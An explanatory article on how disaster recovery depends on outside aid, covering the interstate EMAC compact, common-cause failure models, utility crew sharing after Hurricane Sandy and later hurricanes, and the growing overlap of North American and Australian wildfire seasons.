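# Outside aid in disaster recovery, and what happens when every region fails at once

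## How outside aid works and the assumption behind it

Disaster recovery is the work of getting a place running again after a hurricane, an earthquake, an epidemic or a large technical failure. It includes clearing roads, reconnecting power and water, treating the injured and sheltering people who have lost their homes. Few places can do all of this alone, so most rely on outside aid, which is people, equipment, goods, money or spare capacity from places the disaster missed. Spare capacity is the staff, machines or production a region has beyond its everyday needs. Emergency managers call the aid mutual aid when it comes under a standing agreement and each member that helps now expects help later.

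Outside aid depends on some regions being unharmed. A pandemic, a severe solar storm or a faulty update to widely used software can hit the helpers at the same time as the people they would have helped, and so could a failure of AI systems that many regions had come to rely on. How badly recovery then goes depends partly on what the aid agreements provide for and partly on how much of the work the outside helpers would have done.

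### What arrives, and how a town asks for it

The main American agreement for aid between states is the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, or EMAC. It groups the help a state can request by profession, including search and rescue, public works, medical teams, the National Guard (the states' part-time military forces), animal emergency teams and the people who answer emergency calls. States can also help remotely. A state whose laboratory has flooded can ship newborns' blood samples to a laboratory elsewhere, and mapping specialists can work for an affected state from their own desks, which EMAC calls a virtual mission. Electric utilities have their own similar arrangements for sharing line crews and spare parts.

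People also leave the disaster area for places with spare capacity. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, evacuees settled in all 50 states and in more than 18,700 postal districts, according to *Weaponizing mutual aid* (Greer, 2021), a legal study of American aid agreements. They used empty flats, school places and hospital beds in states such as Texas and Michigan, which no convoy could have brought to Louisiana.

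Outside aid also includes money, much of which comes from the federal government through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a council appointed by President Trump recommended moving more training and spending decisions to states, local governments and tribes over two to three years, though at least half of its recommendations need action by Congress. Aoun Angueira (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that the changes could reduce both the number of disasters the federal government supports and the money it pays out. The council also wants stronger mutual aid and resource sharing, according to the National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026). If the federal government does step back, states will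 rely more on their own resources and on each other.

Greer describes the usual order of requests for help as local, regional, state, federal and international. A town should put all its own people and machines to work before it asks for anyone else's, though it need not have exhausted them. If the town lacks a heavy rescue team, for example, the incident commander asks the surrounding region. If the region has none to give, the request goes to the state, and so on until someone finds a team. Tribal nations can go straight to the federal level because they are sovereign governments. Coordinators have to track each request through these levels so that two places don't fill the same one.

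The inner rings of aid handle most emergencies. The Northridge earthquake of January 1994 collapsed buildings and overpasses around Los Angeles and displaced between 80,000 and 125,000 people. Greer judges that California's own mutual aid system, which the state had recently redesigned, coped well. Before September 11, 2001, New York's fire department had rarely asked outside departments for help, and it had no formal method for doing so. Tens of thousands of responders and volunteers came to lower Manhattan after the attacks, many of them unasked, and without a procedure the organisers could not absorb them in an orderly way.

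### Who asks, who pays and who answers for mistakes

EMAC provides such a procedure between states. It grew out of Hurricane Andrew, which in August 1992 left nearly 200,000 people in southern Florida homeless and 1.3 million without electricity. Florida's governor, Lawton Chiles, proposed a pact among the southern states and territories, and 19 of them signed it the following year. They opened it to the whole country in 1995. The National Emergency Management Association's *The Emergency Management Assistance Compact* (2014) is an insider's account of this history, since the association represents the states' emergency directors and administers the compact, which it did with four full-time staff in 2014. EMAC is an agreement among states, not a federal programme, but the US Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts between states, and it did so in 1996. All 50 states, the District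 of Columbia and four territories now belong.

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 104-321* (1996) sets out how one state requests aid from another. The governor of the affected state first declares an emergency. An official authorised by that state then contacts the corresponding official in another state. The official can make the request by telephone but must confirm it in writing within thirty days. The request has to specify the kind of help, the number of people and machines, roughly how long the state will need them, and where they should report. In practice, the affected state asks the nearest states first, and deployments typically last at least 14 days, according to *Supporting Neighboring States with EMAC Mutual Aid Resources Pivotal to Disaster Response*, by California's emergency office, Cal OES. Once the two states agree on terms, the terms are binding.

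The state that receives help reimburses the sending state for its expenses and for any loss of or damage to equipment, unless the sending state chooses to lend or donate the aid. The sending state pays compensation if its own workers are injured or killed, on the same terms as at home, so if a firefighter from Georgia dies in Florida, Georgia pays. In a lawsuit, visiting workers count as agents of the state that asked for help, and neither they nor the sending state is liable for anything done in good faith, which excludes wilful misconduct, gross negligence and recklessness. A nurse's or engineer's home licence is valid in the host state, subject to any conditions the host's governor sets. Visiting units keep their own leaders but take operational direction from the host.

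Each of these provisions settles a dispute that would otherwise delay aid at the state line. They apply only between states and do not cover mutual aid between counties, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC)* points out. States have their own agreements for that. In California, for example, local governments can aid each other with no expectation of repayment.

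Another clause requires a member that receives a request to act on it, but lets the member withhold whatever it needs for the reasonable protection of its own people. Greer adds that once a state has sent a team, it cannot call the team back until the host releases it. A state that suspects it will be hit next therefore has to decide early, with poor information, and the safe decision is to keep its people at home. He worries that some states will invent a pretext to do this, and that others will remember and retaliate.

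In ordinary years the clause has not stopped much aid. Between 2016 and 2019, more than half of the states asked for help through EMAC, all but one gave some, and the helpers sent more than 29,000 people, according to CSG Midwest's *COVID-19 pandemic strained usual interstate resource sharing during emergencies* (2020), an article from a regional office of the Council of State Governments. That is about 7,000 people a year nationwide. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, which hit the same coast weeks apart in 2005, drew nearly 66,000. The National Emergency Management Association counted a little over 90,000 people sent to more than 160 events up to 2014, so those two storms account for roughly seven in ten of the people sent through the compact by then.

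So EMAC can grow enormously when one part of the country is devastated and the rest is intact. But the figures measure how many people were sent, not how many days they saved, and they come mostly from years when most members had no disaster of their own.

### The assumption

Greer states that such agreements assume the partners will not all suffer the same incident at the same time and to the same extent. He bases this on a legal reading of the agreements and on interviews with emergency officials in California, and he cautions that California's system may not resemble everyone's. EMAC's design relies on this assumption, though no clause states it. Article III even allows for shared emergencies, since it instructs members to work out which ones they "might jointly suffer". But the thirteen articles contain no rule for dividing scarce help among several states that ask at once, and each state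 keeps its right to withhold help.

Outside aid can work if disasters hit states at different times or to different extents. States that are hit lightly can still send something even if every state is hit on the same day, and states that are hit equally hard can take turns if they are hit in different months. Greer argues that the assumption holds for fires, floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, but that pandemics and biological attacks can break it by striking many jurisdictions equally and simultaneously. "Simultaneously" is a little strong for an epidemic, which reaches different cities on different days, and a few weeks' difference can matter a good deal. Still, he is right that the distance between Florida and Oregon, which lets Oregon help Florida after a hurricane, does not stop a germ from reaching both.

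### How many places come to fail together

Reliability engineers have worked on this problem for decades, but with pumps and sensors rather than states. An engineer who installs three pumps when one would be enough is relying on Greer's assumption, and can be wrong in the same way.

A common-mode failure, which engineers more often call a "common cause failure", is the failure of many units at once from one shared cause. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures on risk assessment, divides the shared cause into two parts. The root cause explains why a unit failed, and the coupling factor explains why the others failed with it. Coupling factors are similarities between units, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. With a faulty software update, the root cause is the fault and the coupling factor is that everyone installed it. Members of an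 aid agreement who live far apart have removed location as a coupling factor, but they may share all the others.

A cascade spreads from one unit to the next. For example, when one of several power lines sharing a load fails, the rest take up its share, and the extra load can make another line fail. Zio (2025), who teaches the same distinction, uses the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States as his example. Cascades also cross from one sector to another. Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, a study from Argonne National Laboratory, describes an electrical substation that powers a water utility's pumps, so a fault in the substation can cut off water to households. Because a cascade follows a path, operators can sometimes interrupt it, and places off the path keep working and can help. Mutual aid can also cause a cascade, because a state that has lent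 out its ambulances has fewer for its own emergency, and the rule against early recall makes the shortage worse.

Separate disasters can also strike close together largely by coincidence. In 2004 four hurricanes hit Florida in rapid succession and led to a deployment through EMAC that was unprecedented at the time. The storms shared an ocean and a seasonal weather pattern, but one did not cause the next. The rest of the country still had people to send, and the complaints afterwards were about keeping track of them, sending them with the right equipment and specifying what the state needed.

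A staggered failure reaches every region, but at different times. Rausand gives the example of several gas detectors in one production room where the humidity rises. The humidity is a shared cause that makes every detector more likely to fail, but they will normally fail one after another, perhaps with long gaps between failures. Someone who checks the room often enough can replace each detector as it fails. Whether a shared cause produces a common-mode failure or only a staggered one depends on how the gaps compare with the time a repair takes. For regions, the repair time is how long visiting crews have to stay.

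### A model of recovery time

A toy calculation with invented numbers makes the dependence on outside aid easier to see.

recovery time = repair work ÷ (local crews + visiting crews)

Suppose a storm leaves 50,000 crew-days of repairs, where a crew-day is the work one crew does in a day. A region with 1,000 crews of its own needs 50 days to finish. If 4,000 visiting crews join them, the repairs take 10 days.

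Each additional visitor shortens the job by less than the one before. The first thousand cut it from 50 days to 25, and the next three thousand take off only another 15, so losing some of the aid does far less harm than losing all of it. If half of the 4,000 visitors stay at home, the job takes about 17 days, and if all of them do, it takes 50. A short delay also does fairly little harm. If the visitors need five days to arrive, the job takes 14 days instead of 10.

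The same calculation can account for the timing of storms in different regions. Suppose two such regions rely on the same 4,000 visitors. If the storms come more than ten days apart, the visitors finish in one region and drive to the other, and each region recovers in ten days. If both storms come on the same day, each region gets 2,000 visitors and takes about 17 days to recover.

The model overstates how much visiting crews can do because it treats them as knowing the local equipment, never tiring, and all working at once without getting in each other's way. It also treats a shortage of crews as the limit on repairs. When a repair is waiting on a part that takes months to build, more crews won't speed it up, and outside aid would need to supply the part to be useful.

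Whether 50 days is a nuisance or a catastrophe depends on what runs out in the meantime. The concept of "time to adapt" compares how long a society needs to replace or do without something it depends on with how long it has before serious harm. The US Department of Homeland Security, as quoted by Lewis and Petit, defines resilience as an ability to resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to adversity. This definition doesn't mention time, which often decides the outcome.

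Suppose a water plant has generator fuel for 20 days, again an invented figure. With visiting crews, the grid returns on day 10 and the town hardly notices. Without them, the plant faces 30 days with neither grid nor fuel. The town then needs either more fuel, which is also outside aid, or a fallback, meaning a slower or older way of doing the work, such as carrying water in by truck. Lewis and Petit warn that generators, stored fuel and a priority place in the refuelling queue are not adequate preparation for a power cut, and they want regions to plan together for what to restore first. Outside aid both shortens the repair and lengthens the time a town can hold out, so a disaster that stops the aid takes away both benefits.

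### A model of joint failure

No region can send aid to another if disaster strikes them all at once. If ten regions each have a 10 percent chance of disaster in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that disaster strikes all ten in the same year is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A planner could reasonably ignore a risk that small.

The chance that all ten regions fail together is much higher if a fifth of each region's 10 percent annual risk comes from a single cause that strikes every region at once. That cause occurs in 2 percent of years, so the chance that all ten fail together is also about 2 percent. Ten separate disasters in the same year are so unlikely that they add almost nothing. The probability is about two hundred million times what it would be if the regions' risks were independent, but the average number of regions struck each year is still exactly one.

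This too is an illustration, but the idea has a pedigree. Reliability engineers call the fifth a beta factor. In Rausand's notation a unit's total failure rate λ is the sum of an independent part and a common-cause part λ_c, and

β = λ_c / λ

so that beta is the share of all failures that come from a shared cause. It is also the probability, once a unit has failed, that the failure belongs to a common-mode event. According to Rausand this is the most widely used model of its kind, largely because it adds only one number to the analysis and people can see what the number means. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has a checklist of about 40 questions, on matters such as physical separation and diversity of design, that yields a beta between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic units of a safety system and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors. A fifth is therefore high by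 the standards of equipment that engineers have deliberately kept apart. The conclusion barely needs it. With a beta of 1 percent, all ten regions fail together in one year out of a thousand, which is still ten million times the independent figure.

The model crudely assumes that a shared cause disables either every unit or none, which matters more for regions than for pumps. Real shocks often disable only some regions, say six of ten, or hurt all ten unevenly, and then some aid still moves. Experience with nuclear plant equipment suggests that the model works tolerably for groups of up to three or four units but is too pessimistic for larger ones. The 2 percent should be read as an illustration of how far a modest shared cause can shift the odds, not as an estimate for any actual set of regions.

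### Why pooling saves money, and what it costs

When the two models are combined, each of the ten regions keeps 1,000 crews and lends all of them in any year when it is unhurt. If disaster strikes two regions at once, the other eight can send 4,000 crews to each, and both recover in ten days. Without lending, every region would need 5,000 crews of its own to recover as quickly, for a total of 50,000 instead of the pool's 10,000.

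That saving is the reason such agreements exist. Greer writes that mutual aid lets jurisdictions make the most of what they own while spending as little as possible, and that many of them do not keep enough to manage a major disaster alone. The National Emergency Management Association considers it an achievement that the country can build its capability as a nation rather than separately in each jurisdiction. The arrangement is sensible, because a county that kept crews who sit idle nine years in ten would have less to spend on everything else.

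Experience will tend to support the aid pact even when a shared cause could make every region fail at once. The pool of 10,000 crews is large enough when no more than two regions are down, which is true in 93 percent of years if the risks are independent and 94 percent if there is a shared cause. The shared cause makes the pact look marginally safer by this measure because it concentrates disasters in a few terrible years and leaves the others a little quieter. Even a long record doesn't rule out a shared cause. If joint failure has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, a pact has a better than even chance of going thirty years without one.

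When all the regions fail at once, each has only its own 1,000 crews and needs 50 days to recover. A reserve would help, meaning a stock or team held in advance that can be used even when neighbouring regions are damaged. Ten thousand reserve crews, shared equally and kept somewhere the common cause cannot reach, would cut the recovery time to 25 days. Cutting it to ten days would take 40,000 crews beyond those the regions already have, and the regions would have to pay for them through the 49 years in 50 when the shared cause does not occur.

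## Restoring power after Hurricane Sandy

After Hurricane Sandy struck the northeastern United States in October 2012, tens of thousands of people came from other electricity companies to help restore power, more than for any earlier American storm. But in the days before the storm came ashore, the company that supplies New York City could borrow almost nobody, because many companies kept their crews at home until they knew whether the storm would hit them too.

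### How electric companies borrow crews

The Edison Electric Institute, the association of America's investor-owned electric companies, runs a voluntary crew-sharing programme for its members, and municipal utilities and cooperatives run similar ones. The institute's *Understanding the Electric Power Industry's Response and Restoration Process* explains the steps. A company that needs help asks its regional mutual assistance group, one of six in the country. The group finds out which members have people to spare and helps arrange their travel. A company can request line workers, tree trimmers, damage assessors and call-centre staff. If the region runs short, other regions can send people. Visiting workers get safety training and an overview of the local equipment before they start.

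Stockton (2016) points out in *Superstorm Sandy* that no utility keeps enough people to repair damage on Sandy's scale. A company that tried would struggle to justify the expense to its shareholders or state regulators. Utilities instead borrow crews through mutual aid agreements, whose members promise to send help "when possible". Borrowing works well because stringing wire is much the same everywhere, so a crew from the West Coast can be useful in New York soon after it arrives.

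In 2012 there were nine regional groups of utilities, and three of them divided the Northeast. New York had its own group, so when Sandy approached, the companies Con Edison would normally have asked for help first were preparing for the same storm.

### Thirty-two line workers

On 22 October the National Weather Service warned that Sandy could come ashore anywhere from New Jersey to Connecticut, according to the *Hurricane Sandy Event Analysis Report* (2014) by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. Three days later, four days before landfall, New York City's electric company, Consolidated Edison (Con Edison), asked other utilities for 1,800 line workers and got 32. On 28 October it raised the request to 2,500 and got 171. These staffing figures come from *Utilities Lack Personnel to Handle Next Storm*, a Claims Journal news report from the following summer.

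American Electric Power, an Ohio company with more than five million customers in 11 states, was among the companies that sent nobody before the storm. Its chief operating officer, Bob Powers, told Claims Journal that companies were not going to send people to New York four days before they knew where the storm would land.

This explains the first refusal better than the second. By 26 October, New York's grid operator was already receiving advisories that forecast landfall in southern New Jersey, and Sandy came ashore there, near Atlantic City, on the evening of the 29th. But the storm was so wide that few neighbouring utilities could rule out damage, even knowing where its centre would land. According to the Department of Energy's *Overview of Response to Hurricane Sandy-Nor'easter and Recommendations for Improvement* (2013), hurricane-force winds at their peak extended up to 175 miles from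 the centre, and tropical-storm-force winds up to 500 miles. Utilities throughout the region kept their crews, which the department considered a necessary precaution.

It was reasonable for utilities to keep crews at home in case Sandy hit their own areas. At least a thousand customers lost power in each of 21 states, and the storm did serious damage as far inland as Ohio, West Virginia and Kentucky. Still, much of the destruction was in New York and New Jersey, and utilities kept crews at home across a far larger area.

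Suppose forecasters know that a storm will wreck the networks of two power companies out of ten, but not which two. Each company faces a one-in-five risk and keeps its crews at home. The two that are hit get no help in advance, even though the other eight turn out not to need their own crews. Utilities reimburse each other's costs, so a company that lends crews early gets its money back and perhaps some goodwill. But if its own lines come down while its crews are in Manhattan, its customers wait longer for power and its regulators ask why. Even a fairly small risk can make it sensible for every company to keep its crews at home.

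Outside crews were still delayed after the wind dropped. As Sandy moved north, companies had to inspect, repair and certify their own systems before they released any crews. Crews on the road then faced bad weather, local restrictions and a fuel shortage. Many filling stations had no electricity or had run out of fuel.

Companies had held crews back before Sandy without much harm. During two of three big storms that hit Missouri in 2006 and 2007, utilities in the storm's path kept their workers until the weather had passed. The Missouri utility Ameren still had no difficulty finding help, according to a consultant's report that Claims Journal cites, presumably because enough companies were well out of the storms' reach. During Sandy, fewer companies could be sure they were safe, and those companies were further away.

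A hurricane moves on, and within days everyone knows who needs help. Stockton argues that utilities would not have that certainty in a nationwide cyberattack on the grid, because attackers could strike anywhere and then strike again. Chief executives whose systems still worked would have to consider that theirs might be next. The reluctance to send help that lasted for days in 2012 could then last as long as the attack seemed unfinished.

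### What the crews did when they came

Con Edison eventually used 5,600 mutual aid workers and contractors, more than twice its second request. About 67,000 people from 80 utilities helped restore power across the storm area. That total includes engineers, tree crews and support staff as well as line workers. Three federal power agencies sent another 235 people and roughly 200 pieces of equipment, and the military flew in equipment from Washington State and California.

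Within two weeks of landfall, workers had restored power to 99 percent of customers, excluding those whose buildings were too badly damaged to reconnect, according to the Department of Energy. Con Edison reported 98 percent for its own customers within 12 days. New England's grid operator reported that restoration took 7 days, while the operator whose territory includes New Jersey reported 31. Long Island was still below 95 percent on 9 November, two days after another storm cut off power to 150,000 more customers across the region.

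Equipment was in short supply, as well as crews. Con Edison used six months' worth of poles and transformers in one week. *National Electricity Emergency Response Capabilities* (Folga, McLamore and colleagues, 2016), a study from Argonne National Laboratory, found no manufacturer of wooden utility poles in the Northeast, and a lack of poles slowed the repairs there.

Folga and colleagues judge that power would have come back more slowly without the borrowed workers. This is almost certainly right, but it is much harder to estimate how many days the workers saved, or how many days New York lost because they came late. Con Edison received outside aid late, which, according to the recovery-time formula, is much less harmful than receiving none.

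### Too few workers, or workers in the wrong place

New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, convened a panel called the Moreland Commission to investigate how the state's utilities had prepared and responded. In its June 2013 report, the commission harshly criticised the utilities, concluding that they lacked the field staff needed for large storms and that the country needed national reforms. It suggested training National Guard troops to help restore power. It also wanted the industry to include contractors when sharing out crews before a storm, because the mutual aid programme then covered only utilities' own employees.

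In June 2012 American utilities employed 61,000 line workers, 4.1 percent fewer than in 1999, though more than the 54,070 they had in 2009. Contractors had doubled their employment of line workers since 2002, and paid about 11 percent less per hour than utilities did. Folga and colleagues report that utilities' own line staff had fallen much further, by 25 to 30 percent since deregulation, but their source is an article by the electrical workers' union. The labour statistics are more reliable, and they suggest that much of the work moved to contractors rather than disappearing. Gregg Edeson, a retired lineman turned consultant, told Claims Journal that utilities were trying to staff for ordinary work and ordinary storms, and would count on mutual aid for the rare enormous one. Utilities can't train extra line workers at short notice, because it takes about five years to qualify.

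David Owens, then an executive vice president of the Edison Electric Institute, replied that he did not think the programme had failed, and called the damage unprecedented and unforeseen. "Unforeseen" overstates the surprise, since there was a public warning a week ahead, although the forecasts did get worse as the storm approached. On the afternoon of 27 October, New York's grid operator expected a surge of 7 to 9 feet in the city, and by that evening it expected 9 to 11.

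Owens makes the stronger case about the two weeks after landfall, and the commission does about the days before it. But a staff shortage only partly explains why Con Edison got 32 people. If Con Edison had employed more line workers itself, they would have been in New York when the storm hit, while more line workers in Ohio would have helped only if their employer had felt able to spare them.

Local hiring also has limits. Folga and colleagues estimate that a repeat of the 1926 Miami hurricane would require 52,000 mutual assistance workers. Florida had 7,330 line workers in 2015. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake on California's San Andreas fault would require 147,000 mutual assistance workers, more than the roughly 114,000 line workers in the entire country, although not all of the helpers would need to be line workers. The estimated repair times for the hurricanes, two weeks to a month in Miami's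 case, assume that crews from other regions are available.

### The National Response Event framework

The industry changed its procedures in September 2013. The three northeastern groups merged into one covering 21 companies in 13 states and parts of Canada, so a company in New York could draw on a wider area before it had to approach another group. The Edison Electric Institute's board also approved a plan for a National Response Event, a natural or man-made event that causes, or is forecast to cause, widespread power cuts and requires workers from more than one regional group. The industry can therefore start allocating crews before a storm arrives.

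In such an event, a standing committee of senior executives from around the country activates a national team, which weighs the requests and assigns people to companies. Companies first keep the commitments they have already made. Owens (2014) told a federal advisory committee, in *Update on the Industry’s Partnership with Government on Power Restoration and Resiliency*, that all available crews then go into one pool for the whole country, whichever regional group they belong to. The pool includes contractors, as the Moreland Commission had wanted. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners, which represents state regulators, passed a resolution in favour of national allocation by the industry. In 2019 the industry added a lower tier of extra support for disasters that affect a single region, and kept national allocation for those that affect several.

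The electric companies therefore have a procedure for dividing scarce help among several places that ask at once, which the states' compact lacks. It should also stop companies from competing for the same contractors. However, the team can allocate only the crews that are available, and the programme is still voluntary, so a company that thinks it may be hit next can presumably say that it has nobody to spare. National pooling makes such refusals less damaging, because distant companies with no reason to worry are in the pool from the start. It would help much less if every company were worried.

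### Storms close together

Two hurricanes tested the framework in 2017. Harvey flooded parts of Texas and Louisiana in August, and about 10,000 workers restored power there. In September, Irma cut power to 6.7 million customers, nearly two-thirds of all customers in Florida, and more than 60,000 workers responded. Electric Perspectives' *Maintaining a Flexible and Effective Mutual Assistance System*, an article by the chief executive of the utility Entergy, credits the framework with helping in both cases. He was not a neutral judge, and the timing also helped, because the industry had finished the smaller Harvey job before the Irma job began.

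The storms of 2024 overlapped. On the afternoon of 26 September, hours before Hurricane Helene reached Florida, the Edison Electric Institute (2024) counted nearly 50,000 workers from at least 27 states already committed to the response. This count isn't directly comparable with Con Edison's 32, because it covers every company in the storm's path. The workers were committed before anyone knew where the worst damage would be, and Helene went on to cut power as far north as Ohio and Indiana.

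Hurricane Milton crossed Florida less than two weeks later, while crews were still rebuilding lines in the Carolinas. The Department of Energy (2024) reported that utilities moved workers into Florida before the storm and kept others where they were. More than 50,000 people from at least 43 states were in position for Milton. Some had just come from working on Helene. Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia and other cities, for example, sent teams to Florida as they finished their Helene work in Georgia and North Carolina. The two totals of 50,000 therefore overlap, and adding them would overstate how many people the industry found.

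Outages from Milton peaked at about 3.4 million customers on 10 October and had fallen by nearly 90 percent four days later, according to the Edison Electric Institute (2024). Recovery from Helene took longer in the worst-hit places. Over a million customers lost power in North Carolina and another 1.1 million in Georgia. By 11 October, 15 days after landfall, North Carolina was 95 percent restored and Georgia 97 percent, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Situation Report* (2024). Both had reached 99 percent by the department's 15 October report.

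Most of the Helene work was done when Milton arrived, so the same people could do some of the work for both storms. It isn't clear from these figures whether Milton slowed the last repairs in the Carolinas. Some of the hardest-hit areas needed new lines rather than repairs, and building those would have taken a long time even without Milton.

The industry can still gather crews on this scale. *Winter Storm Fern* (T&D World, 2026) reports that more than 65,000 workers from at least 44 states and Canada were restoring power after an ice storm in January 2026. Strengthening the grid can also reduce power cuts. When Hurricane Isaias hit the Southeast in October 2026, about 950,000 customers were without power at the peak, and 160,000 still were as the recovery entered its third day (Walton, 2026, *160K customers without power in Southeastern US*). Utilities said that grid improvements had kept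 other customers from losing power, and Florida Power & Light said its underground lines had performed eight times better than its overhead ones. Such improvements would still help if no neighbour could send crews, because a line that survives the storm doesn't need them.

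## Wildfire crews shared between North America and Australia

Utilities could move crews from Hurricane Helene to Hurricane Milton because the storms came almost two weeks apart. Fire agencies in North America and Australia have relied on a gap of months. The fire season usually ran from June to October on the west coast of North America and from October to March in eastern Australia, according to the Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research's *Climate change increases the risk of simultaneous wildfires*. Each side could therefore send people abroad while its own forests were fairly safe. Both seasons are getting longer as the climate warms, which leaves less time each year when either side can safely send help.

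### What the partners lend each other

American and Australian foresters have exchanged study tours since 1951. The US Department of Agriculture, which includes the Forest Service, dates the first firefighting deployment to 2000, when 96 people from Australia and New Zealand went to the United States. The first American deployment to Australia followed in January 2003. *Drivers of international fire management personnel deployed to the United States*, by Bloem, Cullen and colleagues, traces the formal American agreements with Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Mexico to the early 2000s.

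The partners lend firefighting crews, as well as managers and specialists who plan operations, direct aircraft and oversee safety. Australia and the US also lend each other large air tankers in the off-season, according to Australian Aviation's *Winter wildfires may stop US lending Australia aircraft*. The US pays for the people it receives. Australian states and Canadian provinces decide whether to release their people. Agencies in all three countries use similar command systems, which makes it easier for an Australian safety officer to join an American team. Help can take days or weeks to arrive, so it is more useful against a fire that burns for a month than against one that destroys a suburb overnight.

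Bloem and colleagues point out that, unlike in most disasters, skilled crews can limit the damage from a wildfire while it is happening. Line crews who arrive after a hurricane can only repair what the wind has already broken. The recovery-time formula assumed a fixed amount of work for local and visiting crews to share, but in a wildfire that amount can grow while the visitors are on their way.

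The exchange has worked well in both directions. In August 2018 Australia and New Zealand sent more than 138 people to fires in Northern California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and Australia have long fought fires together* (2025). The US sent 200 federal firefighters to Australia during the Black Summer bushfires of 2019–20. One of them, Joel Kerley, found that the Australian crews, mostly volunteers, were exhausted and had had no days off, and the Americans' help allowed them to rest.

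Much larger deployments are possible. *Drivers and Impacts of the Record-Breaking 2023 Wildfire Season in Canada* reports that more than 5,500 people from 12 countries and the European Union helped Canada in 2023, when the country spent a record 120 consecutive days at its highest alert level.

### How far the two seasons overlap

*Increasing Fire Weather Season Overlap Between North America and Australia* (Richardson, Ribeiro and Batibeniz, 2025) measured how many days a year the fire seasons of western North America and eastern Australia overlap. It used the Canadian Fire Weather Index, which combines temperature, humidity, wind and rainfall into one number for fire danger. An earlier version of the work, *Overlapping US-Australia fire seasons reduce the window of opportunity for firefighting cooperation* (Ribeiro, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), counts a "fire weather day" whenever the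 index exceeds a threshold based on the region's own climate. An overlapping day is a fire weather day in both regions.

The researchers used ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather from observations and a forecasting model, to study the past, and four climate models to study the future. Modellers had run each climate model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which helps separate a lasting trend from chance variation in any single run.

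The overlap between the North American and Australian fire seasons has grown by about one day a year since 1979. It averages about seven weeks a year, according to *Change needed after alarming overlap in fires in Australia, North America*, a Cosmos article by two of the researchers. If the growth was steady, the overlap would have risen from roughly four weeks in 1979 to roughly ten now. The Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research puts the likelihood of overlap between July and December at around 75 percent, which presumably means that about three-quarters of the overlapping days fall in those months. The risk is greatest in the Australian spring, when Australia's season is starting and North America's has not finished.

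Most of the change in overlap comes from Australia, where the fire season has lengthened nearly twice as fast as in western North America. The researchers don't yet know why. From year to year, the length of the Australian season and the amount of overlap have a correlation above 0.9. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, also affects the overlap. It usually raises fire danger in eastern Australia, while western North America tends to have longer seasons in the opposite phase, La Niña. But when El Niño's warming is strongest in the central Pacific, the overlap tends to be large.

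The models project 4 to 29 more days of overlap a year by 2050. The researchers think the range is wide because the models differ on Australian rainfall, with drier projections giving more overlap. At the recent rate of growth, the overlap would increase by about 25 days by then, so most of the projected range implies slower growth.

### The same trend worldwide

In *Increasing synchronicity of global extreme fire weather*, Yin, Abatzoglou and colleagues (2026) applied the same index to the whole world from 1979 to 2024. They divided the land into 14 regions and counted the days of synchronous fire weather within and between them. Fire weather is synchronous within a region on a day when at least 30 percent of the region's burnable wildland is above the 90th percentile of the index, a level normally exceeded on only a tenth of days. It is synchronous between two regions when the average index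 in both is above that level on the same day. Synchronicity within a region makes it harder for neighbours to help each other, and synchronicity between regions makes it harder for distant partners to help.

Synchronicity within regions increased significantly in 10 of the 14 regions, and synchronicity between regions increased significantly in 12. In several regions, including South America, Africa and the mainland United States, the yearly number of days shared with another region was three to seven times higher in 2001–2024 than in 1979–2000. Synchronicity within Southeast Asia decreased, probably because the air became more humid. The researchers repeated the calculation after removing the modelled effect of climate change from the weather data, and attribute more than half of the increase in most regions to human-caused warming. Stricter and looser thresholds gave similar patterns.

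If two countries each had such extreme weather on a tenth of days, independently of each other, they would share three or four of those days a year by chance. Portugal and Spain share 19, and the number is rising by three a decade. The United States and South Africa share four, rising by 1.2 a decade, according to the University of East Anglia, where one of the researchers works. So although those two countries are in opposite hemispheres, their extreme days already coincide about as often as chance would predict.

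Yin and colleagues find that Australia's extreme fire weather rarely coincides with any other region's, and that its overlap with the United States between August and October is still limited. Richardson and colleagues found seven weeks of overlap, but the two teams measured different things. Yin and colleagues averaged the index over the whole of Australia and the whole mainland United States, and they warn that regions this large can hide what happens in places such as the American West. Richardson and colleagues looked at the areas on either side of the Pacific that exchange the most help. They evidently also used a lower threshold, since seven weeks is more than a tenth of the year.

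North America and Australia therefore often face some fire danger on the same day, but still rarely face extreme danger together. The days of some danger may matter more for lending, because a fire chief at the start of a dry spring, like the utilities before Sandy, has reason to keep crews that might be needed at home.

Both studies, though, only identify days when the weather would favour fire in two places at once. They don't count fires or refusals. Whether anything burns also depends on fuel, sparks and how quickly firefighters respond.

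### Requests that nobody filled

American dispatch records provide more direct evidence of shortages. The US rates its preparedness each day from level 1, when it has plenty of firefighting capacity to spare, to level 5, when fires have nearly exhausted the national supply. It considers asking for foreign help at levels 4 and 5. Bloem and colleagues found that foreign crews or managers came in only four seasons between 2008 and 2020. They were present on only 22 percent of level 4 days and 45 percent of level 5 days.

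When local dispatchers run short, they pass requests up to a national coordination centre, which records the ones it cannot fill. The table combines the National Interagency Fire Center's figures for 2021, the 2023 figures reproduced in *Incident Management Team Mobilizations*, and figures from the National Interagency Coordination Center's *Wildland Fire Summary and Statistics Annual Report 2025*. The 2025 report also lists the preparedness levels for every year.

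| Year | Days at level 4 or 5 | Crew requests | Filled | Cancelled | Unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 99 | 4,605 | 1,243 | 1,504 | 1,858 (40%) |
| 2023 | 21 | 2,022 | 1,212 | 260 | 550 (27%) |
| 2025 | 50 | 2,126 | 1,530 | 264 | 332 (16%) |

In 2021 the US spent 68 days at level 5, the longest period since records began in 1990, and the centre left more crew requests unfilled than it filled. Foreign help that year consisted of two Canadian crews, one Canadian manager and one Australian air tanker. Canada had little to spare, because a heat dome and a long drought had kept its own firefighters busy too.

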